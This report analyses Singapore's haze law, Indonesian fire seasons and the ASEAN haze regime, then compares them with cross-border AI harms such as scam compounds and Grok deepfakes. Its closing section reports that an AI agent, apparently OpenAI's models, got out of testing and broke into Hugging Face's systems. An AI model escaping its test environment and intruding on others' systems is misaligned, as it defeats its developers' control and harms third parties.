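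Singapore's parliament may make burning in Sumatra an offence, and its officials may search an office in Singapore or question a director who lands at Changi Airport. They may not interview villagers in Jambi or seize a plantation's records there unless Indonesia consents. The 2014 law respected this limit. To demand information from a foreign company with no office in Singapore, an official normally had to hand the notice to one of the company's officers while that officer was in Singapore.

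In 2016, Indonesia's environment minister objected that Singapore was entering her country's legal domain, without distinguishing between making law and enforcing it. Her legal argument was weak because Singapore had sent no investigators to Indonesia. But her objection would make sense to an executive in Jakarta who is afraid to visit Singapore for fear of arrest.

### What became of the 2015 cases

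Singapore first used the law a year after it took effect. On 25 September 2015, the Singapore government announced in *Singapore Sends Notices to Four Indonesian Companies* (2015) that the air had met the haze threshold in four periods since 10 September. It had written to four Indonesian companies and asked the paper producer APP for information. The number of companies later rose to six, as Fu told parliament in *Written Reply by Ms Grace Fu, Minister for Sustainability and the Environment*.

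Two of the six cases ended without charges. The companies, PT Bumi Sriwijaya Sentosa and PT Wachyuni Mandira, told investigators that they had no links to the affected land before the fires. The agency looked into this and accepted it, according to Global Paper Money, a trade site. The other four companies all supplied APP, and their cases remained open. The court warrant that had angered Jakarta was for a director of one of these four, and he risked detention if he entered Singapore.

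None of the four cases reached trial. Singapore had not prosecuted any company under the law by 30 October 2026, according to CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore’s haze law* (2026).

The presumptions made it fairly easy to build a case on paper. The main obstacles were probably that Singapore lacked defendants it could bring to court and had little power to punish those who did not answer its questions. Indonesia could take its own companies to court, and in 2016 an Indonesian appeal court ordered PT Bumi Mekar Hijau, another APP supplier, to pay about US$6 million over fires in 2014. That was several times the maximum a Singaporean court could have imposed. Balakrishnan had told parliament in 2014 that he did not expect many prosecutions in the near future.

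### The notices of 2026

The agency sent preventive notices to seven Indonesian companies on 16 October 2026 and to three more by 27 October. Most of the ten grow pulpwood or oil palm in Sumatra and Kalimantan.

These notices came late. Singapore had its first stretch of unhealthy air on 4 September, and the regional weather centre had raised its alert to the highest level nine days earlier. The law let the agency send a notice as soon as smoke was likely to move towards Singapore. Officials needed time to match fires to companies, but by mid-October the notices could no longer prevent much, because the last unhealthy spell ended on 26 October.

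On 23 October the agency demanded information from ten companies registered in Singapore. They included the palm oil companies Wilmar International and First Resources, and two businesses in Indonesia's Sinar Mas group, APP and Golden Agri. Singapore had also questioned APP in 2015, but this time it approached many more of the plantations' parent companies and buyers.

Singapore then appointed six firms and a lawyer to examine the ten companies' links to the haze, and ministers called in company leaders and warned them to cooperate. *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026) reports that some companies under investigation offered explanations of a kind the law accepts as a defence. First Resources was among them. Eugene Tan, a law academic in Singapore, expected the companies on both lists to "lawyer up to the hilt". By early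 December, Singapore had not publicly charged any of the twenty.

### What parliament changed in November 2026

On 4 November the environment minister, Grace Fu, asked parliament to pass the amendments in a single sitting because evidence might otherwise disappear. Members questioned the size of the new fine and asked why the government had not strengthened the law sooner. CNA's *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial* (2026) reports that they passed the bill unanimously after a debate of about six hours. Balakrishnan had also called the original law "not a silver bullet".

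The table draws mainly on Hamzah and Begum and on EconoTimes' *Singapore Bill Would Raise Haze Fine Cap to S$20 Million* (2026).

| | 2014 law | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | Unhealthy air in Singapore for 24 hours | A fire abroad that creates a risk of haze |
| Maximum fine | S$100,000 a day, S$2 million in total | S$1 million a day, S$20 million in total |
| Profits from burning | No provision | A court can make a convicted company surrender them |
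| Alternative to prosecution | None of comparable size | Civil penalty of up to S$10 million |
| Outside investigators | No provision | Suspected companies must appoint and pay assessors whom the agency specifies |
| Reaching a company with no office in Singapore | Mostly by hand, to an officer visiting Singapore | Also by e-mail, on the agency's website or through the media |
| Defendant who stays abroad | Could stall the case | The hearing can go ahead |
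| Trade and finance | No restrictions | The government can bar dealings with companies that the minister designates |

In the worked example, the maximum fine for five days of haze would rise from S$500,000 to S$5 million, and the company could also lose the S$900,000 it had saved. The total still reaches its cap after 20 days. The new rule on assessors may matter more than the higher fine, because a company that refuses to appoint them risks a fine of up to S$20 million and can no longer count on silence to save it money.

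The amendments let Singapore penalise a company before smoke arrives, but this weakens the argument for jurisdiction. The objective territorial principle fits less well when a fire is still only a risk, because nothing has yet happened in Singapore. Courts have sometimes tried people for conspiracies abroad that had not yet taken effect in the court's own country, but those people intended to commit a crime in that country, whereas a plantation company does not burn peat in order to send smoke to Singapore. Hazlina Abdul Halim, a member of parliament, also questioned the shift from actual harm to "risk of harm" and asked for clear legal boundaries, according to CNA's *Hazlina Abdul Halim on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill* (2026). The government could reduce both problems by prosecuting only when smoke is clearly heading for Singapore.

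The changes apply even to the fires of 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs*. But Singapore's constitution forbids a heavier punishment than the law prescribed at the time of the offence, so the larger fines should apply only to conduct after the changes take effect. Restrictions on trade and lending are not formally punishments, so the government can more plausibly impose them on a company over its fires in October.

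### Fines, buyers and lenders

Simon Tay considers the power to make a company "a corporate pariah" more significant than any fine (Begum, 2026, *Singapore's stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies 'corporate pariahs'*). He is probably right about the largest groups. The new maximum fine is about US$15.6 million, while Wilmar's annual revenue exceeds US$60 billion. A group of that size could pay the fine without changing how it does business, but it could not easily operate without banks.

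Commercial pressure also worked faster than the law in 2015. Within weeks of the first notices, the charity that runs Singapore's green label scheme suspended the label for APP's local distributor, and the supermarket boycott followed, all before any court had ruled. But Singapore buys only a tiny share of APP's paper, so the lost sales were small.

Lenders have more influence over plantation companies than shoppers do, because the companies usually have to borrow long before they earn anything. An oil palm takes about three years to bear fruit, and pulpwood takes longer to grow. Singapore's banking association published guidelines on responsible lending in October 2015, but each bank decided how strictly to apply them. Under the amended law, the government can forbid a bank to serve a designated company and fine the bank up to S$1 million for each breach.

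The amendments also close a gap in the 2014 law, which covered companies that managed a plantation but not those that only bought from one. The agency can now issue notices requiring forestry and farming companies to keep haze-linked businesses out of their supply chains, and retailers that sell a designated company's palm oil or paper may also receive them. Eugene Tan expects companies to audit their suppliers as a result, but questions how well the audits will work because reliable information from the plantations is scarce.

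Designation is powerful partly because it requires little proof. A fine requires a conviction, and a civil penalty requires at least a case against the company, but the minister can designate a company on suspicion or because it failed to comply with a notice. EconoTimes notes that designation does not establish responsibility for a fire, but a bank that has to cut off a customer is unlikely to care about the distinction. The 2015 cases suggest that such suspicion can often be wrong, since the agency eventually accepted that two of the six companies had no link to the burned land before the fires. If Singapore had designated all six at the start, it would have cut those two off from banks and customers by mistake.

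### Companies with and without assets in Singapore

How a company responds depends largely on what it could lose in Singapore. Wilmar, First Resources and Golden Agri are all listed on the Singapore Exchange. They have directors whom officials can question, offices they can search and property that a court can seize to pay a fine. Their investors will also ask why the agency has contacted the company. Even if such a company thinks Singapore's case is weak, it has good reason to answer quickly and hire good lawyers.

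A plantation company with no office, bank account or customers in Singapore has much less reason to reply. Singapore can now e-mail it a notice and try it in its absence, but would have difficulty collecting the fine because courts do not generally enforce another country's criminal fines. Indonesian courts do not enforce foreign civil judgments either, so a person who won damages in Singapore would have to sue again in Indonesia. Fu acknowledged that the new ways of delivering documents may not compel cooperation.

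Singapore can still put pressure on such a company through its buyers and lenders. If the company sells pulp to APP or borrows from a Singaporean bank, APP or the bank can demand changes as a condition of doing business. Sean Tseng, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Begum that designation puts everyone who deals with a company at risk, which gives the company a strong reason to comply with the notices it receives.

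This pressure fails if the company can find other buyers and lenders. India and China buy large amounts of Indonesian palm oil, and many of their importers ask few questions about fires. A group could also avoid Singapore's law by selling its riskiest concessions to a private owner with no ties to Singapore. The group would then be safe from prosecution over later fires there, but the sale would not necessarily stop them.

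## Whether the haze regime reduced the haze

Indonesia has had three severe fire seasons, in 2015, 2019 and 2026, since the haze agreement began to bind it in March 2015. In 2016 ASEAN's governments adopted a roadmap towards a region free of transboundary haze by 2020, but they missed that target. The air then stayed fairly clear for a few years, which Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, attributed to the Covid-19 pandemic and wet weather. By 2023 smoke was crossing borders again. The treaty may still have reduced the haze without ending it, so the question is whether the fires would have been worse without the treaty.

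### Seven fire seasons

*El Niño* (Keating, 2026) gives carbon emissions for 1997 and 2015 from the Global Fire Emissions Database, which researchers compile largely from satellite data. *EU* (Bloomberg, 2019) and *Incendi devastanti in Indonesia, è emergenza ambientale* (Vitetta, 2026) give the emissions for 2019 and 2026, which are estimates by Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. *A look back at South-east Asia’s strongest fire and haze episodes* (Begum, 2026) gives Singapore's air readings for 1997, 2015 and 2026.

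| Year | Area burned in Indonesia (hectares) | Carbon released (million tonnes) | Peak PSI in Singapore | El Niño | Stage of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Up to about 10 million, including early 1998 | Just over 800 | 226 | Very strong | Cooperation plan, no treaty |
| 2006 | No comparable total | Less than in 2015 | 150 | Weak | Treaty in force without Indonesia |
| 2013 | About 163,000 in part of Riau in June | About 31 from the same fires | 401 | None | Treaty in force without Indonesia |
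| 2015 | 2.6 million | 333 | Above 300 | Very strong | Indonesia bound since March |
| 2019 | 1.65 million (official) | About 190 | About 150 | Weak | Full ratification |
| 2023 | 1.16 million (official) | Below average | About 120 | Strong | Full ratification |
| 2026 | 2.88 million by the end of October | Nearly 200, including Papua New Guinea | 230 | Very strong | Full ratification, haze centre not open |

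Small differences between rows mean little because the methods changed. The PSI readings for 1997, 2006 and 2013 are three-hour averages, which peak higher than the 24-hour averages in the later rows. But Singapore's index did not count the finest particles until 2014.

Singapore's air quality is also a poor guide to how much land burned. Smoke there reached a record in June 2013, without an El Niño, because the wind blew straight from Riau. The fires covered a small fraction of the area that burned in 2026. Malaysia and Singapore can therefore have two weeks of severe haze in a year when Indonesia as a whole has few fires.

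The regime looks best if one compares only the years with a very strong El Niño. Fires released just over 800 million tonnes of carbon in 1997, 333 million in 2015 and nearly 200 million in 2026. But most of that fall came between 1997 and 2015, and Indonesia was outside the treaty for almost all of that time. The 1997 starting point was also unusual, because Indonesia's government had recently cut thousands of kilometres of canals through about a million hectares of peat swamp in Central Kalimantan for a rice-growing project that failed. Much of the forest that burned there in 1997 could not burn again in later fires.

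### How severe the 2026 season was

Fires in Indonesia burned 2.88 million hectares, according to Nusantara Atlas, a site that tracks deforestation and burned land by satellite. That is nearly a million hectares more than the site's September count, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026). The site's founder, David Gaveau, who led the mapping of the 2013 fires in Riau, called the new figure conservative, partly because smoke had hidden some of the burned land. As of 11 November, Indonesia's government had not updated its July total of 202,000 hectares and said it needed more time to analyse the data. Vitetta gives a far higher total of 8.8 million hectares, but the Nusantara Atlas figure is safer to use because it comes from mapped burn scars.

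By that measure, 2026 was worse than 2019, previously the worst year in the site's records. But the ranking depends on the method. In a 2021 paper, Gaveau and colleagues used sharper satellite images to map 3.1 million hectares of burned land in 2019, nearly twice the official figure.

Forecasters had disagreed about how bad the season would get. In early September, Keating reported that emissions were on track to match those of 2015, while experts cited in *Haze caused by many factors, but repeat of 2015 crisis unlikely* (Begum, 2026) expected a milder season because El Niño had started later. Health Policy Watch's *Indonesian Wildfires Cause Air Pollution Levels to Rise to Hazardous Levels* (2026) reported that Indonesia's August emissions were the highest for that month since at least 2003. The milder forecast proved closer on carbon emissions, if the two databases are roughly comparable.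 Singapore had 18 consecutive days of unhealthy air in 2026, compared with 15 in 2015, although the peak was lower.

The harm to health was large. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change is increasing the severity of El Niño-driven fire weather*, an analysis by an international group of climate scientists, reports about 12.5 million people exposed to the smoke and 400,000 respiratory infections in Indonesia alone. Vitetta reports an estimate of more than 5,250 deaths from smoke.

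Dividing carbon released by area burned gives about 128 tonnes per hectare for the 2015 fires and less than 70 for the 2026 fires. Burning peat releases far more carbon than burning grass or scrub, so less peat may have burned in 2026, or it may have burned less deeply. But the two years' carbon figures come from different databases and their area figures from different maps, and either difference could produce much of the gap.

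### The estimate of 100,300 early deaths

*Public health impacts of the severe haze in Equatorial Asia* (Koplitz, Mickley and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the 2015 haze caused 100,300 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. It is the best-known study of the harm from any of these seasons.

The researchers ran a computer model of the atmosphere backwards to calculate how smoke from each grid cell, roughly 55 by 75 kilometres, affected people in each country. For a given amount of smoke from a cell, the model calculated how much it would add to the fine particles that an average person breathed. The researchers multiplied these values by satellite-based estimates of the smoke each cell had emitted in 2015, and added up the results. To save computing time, they used the winds of 2006, when conditions in the Pacific and Indian Oceans had been similar to those in 2015.

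Koplitz and colleagues estimated deaths from exposure by assuming that annual deaths among adults rise by 1 per cent for every extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air, averaged over the year. In a region where 10,000 adults die in a normal year, smoke that adds an average of 30 micrograms for four months and nothing for the other eight would raise the annual average by 10 micrograms. The method would then give 1,000 extra deaths.

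The 1 per cent assumption greatly affects the estimated death toll. Estimates of deaths from the 1997 haze run from 13,200 to 296,000, partly because researchers used different rules and included different groups of people and diseases. The main estimate for 2015 has a range of 26,300 to 174,300, and other researchers later estimated about 44,000 deaths. *100,000 Could Die Due to Indonesia's 2015 Fires* notes that the main estimate left out children.

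All three governments rejected the study. Malaysia said it had found no increase in acute respiratory ailments, AsiaNews (2016) reported. This was a weak reason, because counting respiratory ailments misses the heart attacks and strokes through which fine particles also kill. Indonesian officials had earlier said that the fires killed only a handful of people, according to Climate Home News' *Indonesia’s 2015 fires killed 100,000 people, study estimates* (2016). They could count people who died fighting fires or in hospital with smoke-damaged lungs, but not an elderly man whose heart failed a few months early because of the smoke.

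Singapore had a better objection, that the study's model did not reflect what had happened. The study attributed 2,200 deaths to the haze in Singapore, where about 20,000 people die in a normal year. An 11 per cent increase should be visible in the death records, yet Singapore recorded only a few hundred more deaths in 2015 than in 2014. Some of the deaths may have come later, since the 1 per cent rule draws on studies of long-term exposure. Even so, the figure for Singapore may well be too high, and perhaps the total is too.

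### Why so many Indonesian deaths did not stop the fires

The split between countries is more reliable than the total because the study applied the same 1 per cent rule everywhere. If the true effect were half as large, deaths would halve in each country and the shares would stay the same. Of the 100,300 deaths, the study placed 91,600 (91 per cent) in Indonesia, 6,500 in Malaysia and 2,200 in Singapore.

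Governments usually create international sanctions to make a state care about harm it can otherwise ignore because foreigners suffer it. But in 2015 Indonesia bore most of the harm from its fires itself. By the World Bank's estimates, it lost $16 billion, more than its entire palm oil production had added to the economy the year before. A government that weighed national gains against national losses would have stopped the fires without outside pressure. So the lack of outside enforcement cannot fully explain why the fires continued.

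Indonesia's leaders would probably feel the harm less strongly than the 91 per cent suggests. Indonesia had about 88 per cent of the three countries' combined population, so the average Indonesian was not much more likely to die from the smoke than the average Malaysian or Singaporean. More than half of Indonesians, including most of the national political elite, live on Java, while the worst smoke is usually over Sumatra and Kalimantan. The people who gain from burning are fewer than those it harms, but they include district heads who issue permits and companies that can hire lawyers. If the government counts only a handful of deaths, voters have less reason to punish it.

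These are failures of domestic politics, but outside enforcement might still help. A trade penalty, for example, would hurt exporters who are indifferent to smoke in Palangka Raya, the capital of Central Kalimantan. But its effect would depend on the same ministries and district offices that failed to act when Indonesians were dying.

### Weather, peat policy, prices and budgets

World Weather Attribution compared the 2026 season's rainfall, temperature and dryness of the air with past records and climate models to measure what weather contributed. El Niño affected rainfall far more than climate change did. Climate change raised the season's temperatures the most, adding about 1.6°C according to The Jakarta Post's *Climate change made Indonesian wildfires more severe, scientists say* (2026). El Niño and climate change contributed about equally to the short spells of hot, dry air in which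 fires often start.

The Indian Ocean Dipole, a swing in sea temperatures to Indonesia's west similar to El Niño, can also cause drought. In 2019 El Niño was weak, as MercoPress (2019) reported, but the dipole was exceptionally strong and kept rain away. A comparison that used El Niño alone would make Indonesia's performance in 2019 look worse than it was.

But drought causes haze mainly where people have drained peat. Koplitz and colleagues compared 2015 with 2006 and found that the haze of 2015 caused more than twice as many deaths, with much of the increase due to fires in South Sumatra. Yet satellites detected only about 9 per cent more heat from fires in Sumatra and Kalimantan. The fires had shifted to different land. In Sumatra, the share of this heat from peat rose from 44 to 72 per cent, and the share from pulpwood and timber plantations from 27 to 55 per cent. El Niño was much stronger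 in 2015, but drier weather alone would not move the fires onto plantations.

After 2015 Indonesia's government tried to tackle this cause. President Joko Widodo gave the new peat agency five years to restore about two million hectares. Its crews dammed drainage canals to raise the water table and keep the peat above it moist. A 2016 regulation barred new clearing on peat until officials had decided which areas to protect. Widodo also threatened to dismiss local police and army commanders who let fires spread. In 2018 he froze new oil palm permits for three years, and in 2019 he made permanent an earlier ban on new permits in untouched forest and on peat.

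These measures went further than anything in the haze agreement, but they had weaknesses. The peat agency worked mainly outside company concessions, where it did not need a company's cooperation, and dams need regular repair. The freeze on oil palm permits expired in 2021, and the government did not renew it.

The 2023 season is the best evidence that the measures helped. El Niño was strong, but the official burned area was about 30 per cent smaller than in 2019. Emissions were below average, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Southern tropics wildfire season shows contrasting patterns, says Copernicus*. However, UNDRR's *Indonesia wildfires, 2023* describes a dramatic rise in fires that year and attributes 98 per cent of fires to human activity. This is also only one season, and the much worse season in 2026 suggests that any protection was limited or had worn off.

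Falling palm oil prices are another possible explanation for the improvement. When palm oil is expensive, companies and farmers have more reason to clear land. A 2022 study led by Gaveau found that plantation expansion and forest loss in Indonesia both slowed during the 2010s as palm oil prices fell. Widodo's policies came in the same years, so they may get credit for an improvement that was partly due to the weak market.

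By 2026 several of these influences had reversed. In June CNA reported a warning from the Singapore Institute of International Affairs that demand for biofuel and cuts in Indonesia's budget would add to the danger from El Niño. Biofuel made from palm oil raises demand for land, while budget cuts can mean fewer patrols and less money to maintain dams. Wetlands International's *Urgent Action Needed as El Niño and Climate Change Ramp Up* also cited higher fertiliser prices. Ash makes acidic peat more fertile for a while, so burning becomes more attractive to farmers when fertiliser is expensive.

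Fires in early 2026 support the view that weather only partly explains the haze. More than 32,600 hectares had burned by February, around 20 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank. El Niño did not begin until June. Parts of Sumatra have a short dry spell early in the year, which may account for some of the increase, but the Lowy Institute attributes the region's haze mainly to the profits from converting land.

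### What a fair test of the treaty would need

To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would have to estimate how much would have burned without it. They could use data from the years before Indonesia joined to work out how emissions varied with rainfall, temperature, the area of drained peat and the price of palm oil, then use these relationships to predict emissions in each later season. If actual emissions were consistently lower than predicted, something other than these factors had reduced them.

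Researchers would still have to show that the treaty caused any decline in haze. Singapore's haze law took effect in September 2014, the treaty became binding on Indonesia in March 2015, and Widodo created the peat agency in January 2016. These changes came within sixteen months, so researchers could not separate their effects by timing alone. They would need evidence from inside the Indonesian government, such as budget requests or cabinet papers in which officials justified a measure by citing the treaty.

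A comparison with a place outside the treaty would also help. Papua New Guinea is not an ASEAN member, but it shares an island and much of its weather with Indonesia's Papuan provinces. The comparison would be a poor test of what the treaty did in Sumatra, because the regime has given Papua little attention. However, if fires had increased less on the Indonesian side since 2015, after allowing for differences in land use, the regime might deserve some credit. The early signs from 2026 are not encouraging. Guido van der Werf, a Dutch fire researcher, told Keating that parts of Indonesia including Papua were "burning more than they've ever burned".

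The small number of seasons is a more basic problem. Very strong El Niños have coincided with Indonesia's dry season only three times since 1997, so even with good data, researchers could probably detect a large effect but not a modest one. The record is enough to reject the claim that the regime solved the haze problem, but not to rule out that the regional alerts and meetings prevented, say, a tenth of the smoke.

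### Four explanations for the regime's record

Scholars disagree about how much three decades of cooperation have achieved and why they have not achieved more. Heilmann and the political scientist Paruedee Nguitragool both emphasise the treaty's design, which explains much of how governments dealt with one another. The treaty set no deadlines, so Indonesia could decline help and withhold maps without missing one. But the treaty's design cannot explain why Indonesia also failed to enforce its own ban on burning, which carries prison terms and fines. Governments also chose the treaty's weak terms, so a fuller explanation has to include why they preferred them.

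Non-interference is one such reason. It explains why there are no inspectors and why ministers are careful to blame companies instead of governments. But the norm applies only between states, so it does not stop an Indonesian court from punishing an Indonesian company.

Helena Varkkey, a Malaysian political scientist, argues in *The Haze Problem in Southeast Asia* (2016) that plantation companies and officials protect each other through patronage. Companies appoint retired officials and politicians' associates to their boards, and in return get permits, advance warning of inspections or lenient treatment after a fire. She also finds such ties among Malaysian and Singaporean companies, which gives their home governments a reason to prefer a regional agreement that leaves companies alone.

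Her account fits more of the evidence than the others do. It can explain why both domestic enforcement and the treaty are weak, and why officials kept maps from Indonesians as well as foreigners. It also fits Koplitz and colleagues' observation that many of those accused of illegal burning escape with little punishment.

But patronage does not explain everything. By the Koplitz study's figures, about 38 per cent of the fire heat in Sumatra in 2015, and 57 per cent in Kalimantan, came from land outside company concessions. Many small farmers burn because they cannot afford machines. Patronage also does not easily explain why Widodo moved against the industry in 2016. Presumably the losses of 2015 were large enough to outweigh the companies' influence for a while.

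Charusombat and, more recently, Ryu and Lee judge the regime more favorably, arguing that flexible institutions have slowly improved cooperation. They have a point. In 1997 the region had no treaty, no common alert levels and no routine for offering help across borders. By 2026 it had all three, and Indonesia was willing to pursue companies jointly with Singapore. A stricter treaty might have kept Indonesia out for even longer.

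But there is little evidence that this cooperation has reduced the smoke, and it still has obvious gaps. *S-E Asia experiencing one of the worst haze episodes* (Ang, 2026) reports that Ben Churchill, the World Meteorological Organization's regional director, was still proposing in October 2026 that ASEAN pool its firefighting resources. A shared fleet of aircraft would have been an obvious project for a flexible regime at any time since 1997, and would not have required anyone to judge Indonesia.

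These explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If the treaty's design is the main problem, a protocol with targets and penalties should help. If Varkkey is right, governments would probably weaken such a protocol during negotiations or ignore it later, and Indonesian prosecutors, journalists and voters matter more than treaty terms. The evidence favours her view of why the burning continues, but non-interference better explains why the neighbours have had so little influence over it.

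### Europe's acid rain treaty

Europe's experience with acid rain gives some reason to doubt that the haze agreement failed because it has no sanctions. In the 1970s sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories drifted across borders and acidified lakes and forests, especially in Scandinavia. Neither the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution nor its 1985 sulphur protocol contained penalties. The protocol required the 21 countries that adopted it to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, and together they had cut them by more than half by then.

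So large reductions can follow a treaty without sanctions, but it is less clear that the treaty caused them. Britain refused to join the 1985 protocol, but its emissions also fell by more than 30 per cent by 1993. In a 2005 study, the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified the protocol with those that did not. The countries that ratified cut their emissions, but the protocol itself had no detectable effect. Many of them had probably joined because they already planned the cuts.

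European governments had other reasons to act. West Germany resisted strict controls until scientists reported in the early 1980s that its own forests were dying, and it then became one of the main supporters of controls. Power companies were replacing coal with gas and nuclear energy, and heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. A 1988 directive also limited emissions from large power stations in the European Community, and the European Court of Justice could rule against a government that broke it. Europe therefore had some enforcement that the convention did not provide.

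The convention's main contribution was probably information. A joint programme measured pollution at stations across Europe and used weather models to calculate how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others. A Norwegian minister could tell a British one how much of the acid in Norway's lakes came from Britain, using figures that both governments had helped to produce. ASMC can trace smoke in a broadly similar way, but ASEAN has not turned ASMC's forecasts into an agreed annual account of how much of each member's pollution comes from which source. Such an account would require only the members' consent to publish it, not inspections or sanctions.

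Self-interest did more to cut pollution in West Germany than in Indonesia, although Indonesia suffered far more obvious harm. Much of the difference came from what each government had to control. Most of Europe's sulphur came from large chimneys with known owners, and engineers could fit them with equipment that removed most of the gas. Indonesia has about 13.4 million hectares of peatland, by Wetlands International's count, and companies, villages and officials dispute who controls much of it. Keeping that land wet takes canal dams, clear ownership and officials who enforce the rules even in wet years. Foreign penalties could give Indonesia's government another reason to do this work, but it has never had the kind of control over its peat that let European governments cut sulphur by ordering a limited number of plants to change.

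## How AI harms cross borders and how they differ from smoke

Every haze fire burns inside one state, and that state's government is the one that could put it out. The cause of an AI harm may be much harder to locate. A gang may run a fraud from a building in Cambodia, or a user in one country may make a fake image with software on a server in another. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, may get out of the network where its developer is testing it. The cause may also be a flaw in a model that people in a hundred countries are using on the same day. The location of the cause largely determines which government, if any, can stop the harm.

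### Fraud run from scam compounds

In a scam compound, a criminal group houses hundreds or thousands of workers who defraud people over the internet. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes one at O'Smach in Cambodia that covered about 80 hectares and had 10,000 workers. *Scammers’ abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (McPherson and Kelly) mentions rooms there designed to look like police offices in Singapore and Australia, presumably so workers could pose as officers on video calls. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations crime research institute, cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in the industry. Traffickers brought many of them from other countries.

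The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scammers took roughly $88 billion to $114 billion in 2025 from people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Poppy McPherson, Reuters, July 2026). The estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $38 billion, according to the Singaporean newspaper Tabla. Americans reported losing $10 billion in 2024 to operations based in Southeast Asia (UN News, 2026). These totals cover scams with and without AI. The UNODC figure counts losses by where the victims live, so some of the money probably went to scammers elsewhere.

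One of these frauds crossed a border between two ASEAN members. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency and paid to show them to Indonesians interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging each man to pay for a series of "tasks", at rising prices, until he had sent all he could. The network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

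OpenAI also noted that the paid advertisements seem to have been a key reason men responded. AI therefore probably made a familiar fraud cheaper to run in a foreign language, rather than making it possible. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) quotes Julia Dickson, a Washington researcher, who describes the same use of chatbots for languages that scammers barely speak, along with faked voices and faces.

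Scammers can also buy these tools ready-made. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the American research group C4ADS, draws on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and on the code of two products they used, including a translation program. It reports that obscure companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into such software. The AI developer may therefore see only an ordinary business customer and not the scammers who use that customer's product.

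Developers can ban scammers when they find them. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that may have approached hundreds of people. Acting on an initial lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI closed the network's accounts and passed information to the authorities, but it could not shut down the site where the scammers worked. The workers, some of whom seemed to be captives in debt to their employers, could presumably switch to another company's model.

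Only the local authorities can close a compound, and some officials profit from leaving it open. McPherson reports that UNODC called corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) reports in a press release, *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026), that survivors described border officials who helped recruiters and police who extorted money. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists political protection among six factors that help scam centres grow. Chen Zhi, whom American prosecutors charged in 2025 with running forced-labour scam compounds, had been an adviser to Cambodian prime ministers. His company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

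Where police do act, the gangs tend to move, whereas a plantation company cannot move its peat. UNODC found gangs relocating from Myanmar and Laos to Timor-Leste, the Pacific islands and parts of Africa in search of weak regulation.

ASEAN's response so far resembles its early response to haze. In January 2025 its members signed a declaration on closer cooperation against online scams (Ahmad, 2025, *ASEAN Signs Bangkok Digital Declaration to Fight Cyber Scams*), but a declaration doesn't give neighbouring states the right to enter a scam compound. Journalists could walk through O'Smach in 2026 because the Thai military had bombed and occupied it the previous December, during fighting over a disputed border, so their visit is not a practical model for inspections by other governments.

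### Deepfakes made with a tool from another country

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person, made with AI. The developer of the AI tool, the person who uses it and the person depicted may be in three different countries.

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. The American company xAI developed Grok and ran it on its own computers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and in mid-January the company announced limits on editing pictures of real people.

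It isn't obvious which country was the source state, because responsibility is divided between two governments in a way that it isn't for smoke from one fire. If a man in Johor used Grok to make a fake nude image from a photograph of his neighbour, he and the victim were both Malaysian and only the tool was American. Malaysia could prosecute him without another state's permission, but it would have to find him first, and the company might hold the only record of who had asked for the image. The United States could have regulated the tool but had no particular reason to know about the harm to the neighbour.

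The company could at least restrict Grok for everyone at once, because every request passed through its servers. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, a Chinese program that swaps a caller's face for someone else's during a live video call. Its sellers market it to scammers, and a reporter got it to work on a gaming laptop. If such software runs on the user's own machine, its maker may have little power to stop a fraud.

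Criminals also use deepfakes for sexual extortion. ABC News' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in, beyond Asia* (2026) quotes UNODC researcher Inshik Sim on a "huge jump" in AI-made sexual images of children, but gives no figure. Much of this material passes through encrypted services, so neither the source state nor a foreign government is likely to see it.

In political cases the source may be a government. OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and described a much wider effort that used thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and AI models that the operators ran themselves. Non-interference favours the affected state here, because a secret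 campaign against another country's leader is itself interference. But it is hard to prove who ran such a campaign, and in this case much of the evidence came from one careless user of an American product.

### AI agents that got out of tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not know whose model had carried it out. They learned this five days after the disclosure, when OpenAI said the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

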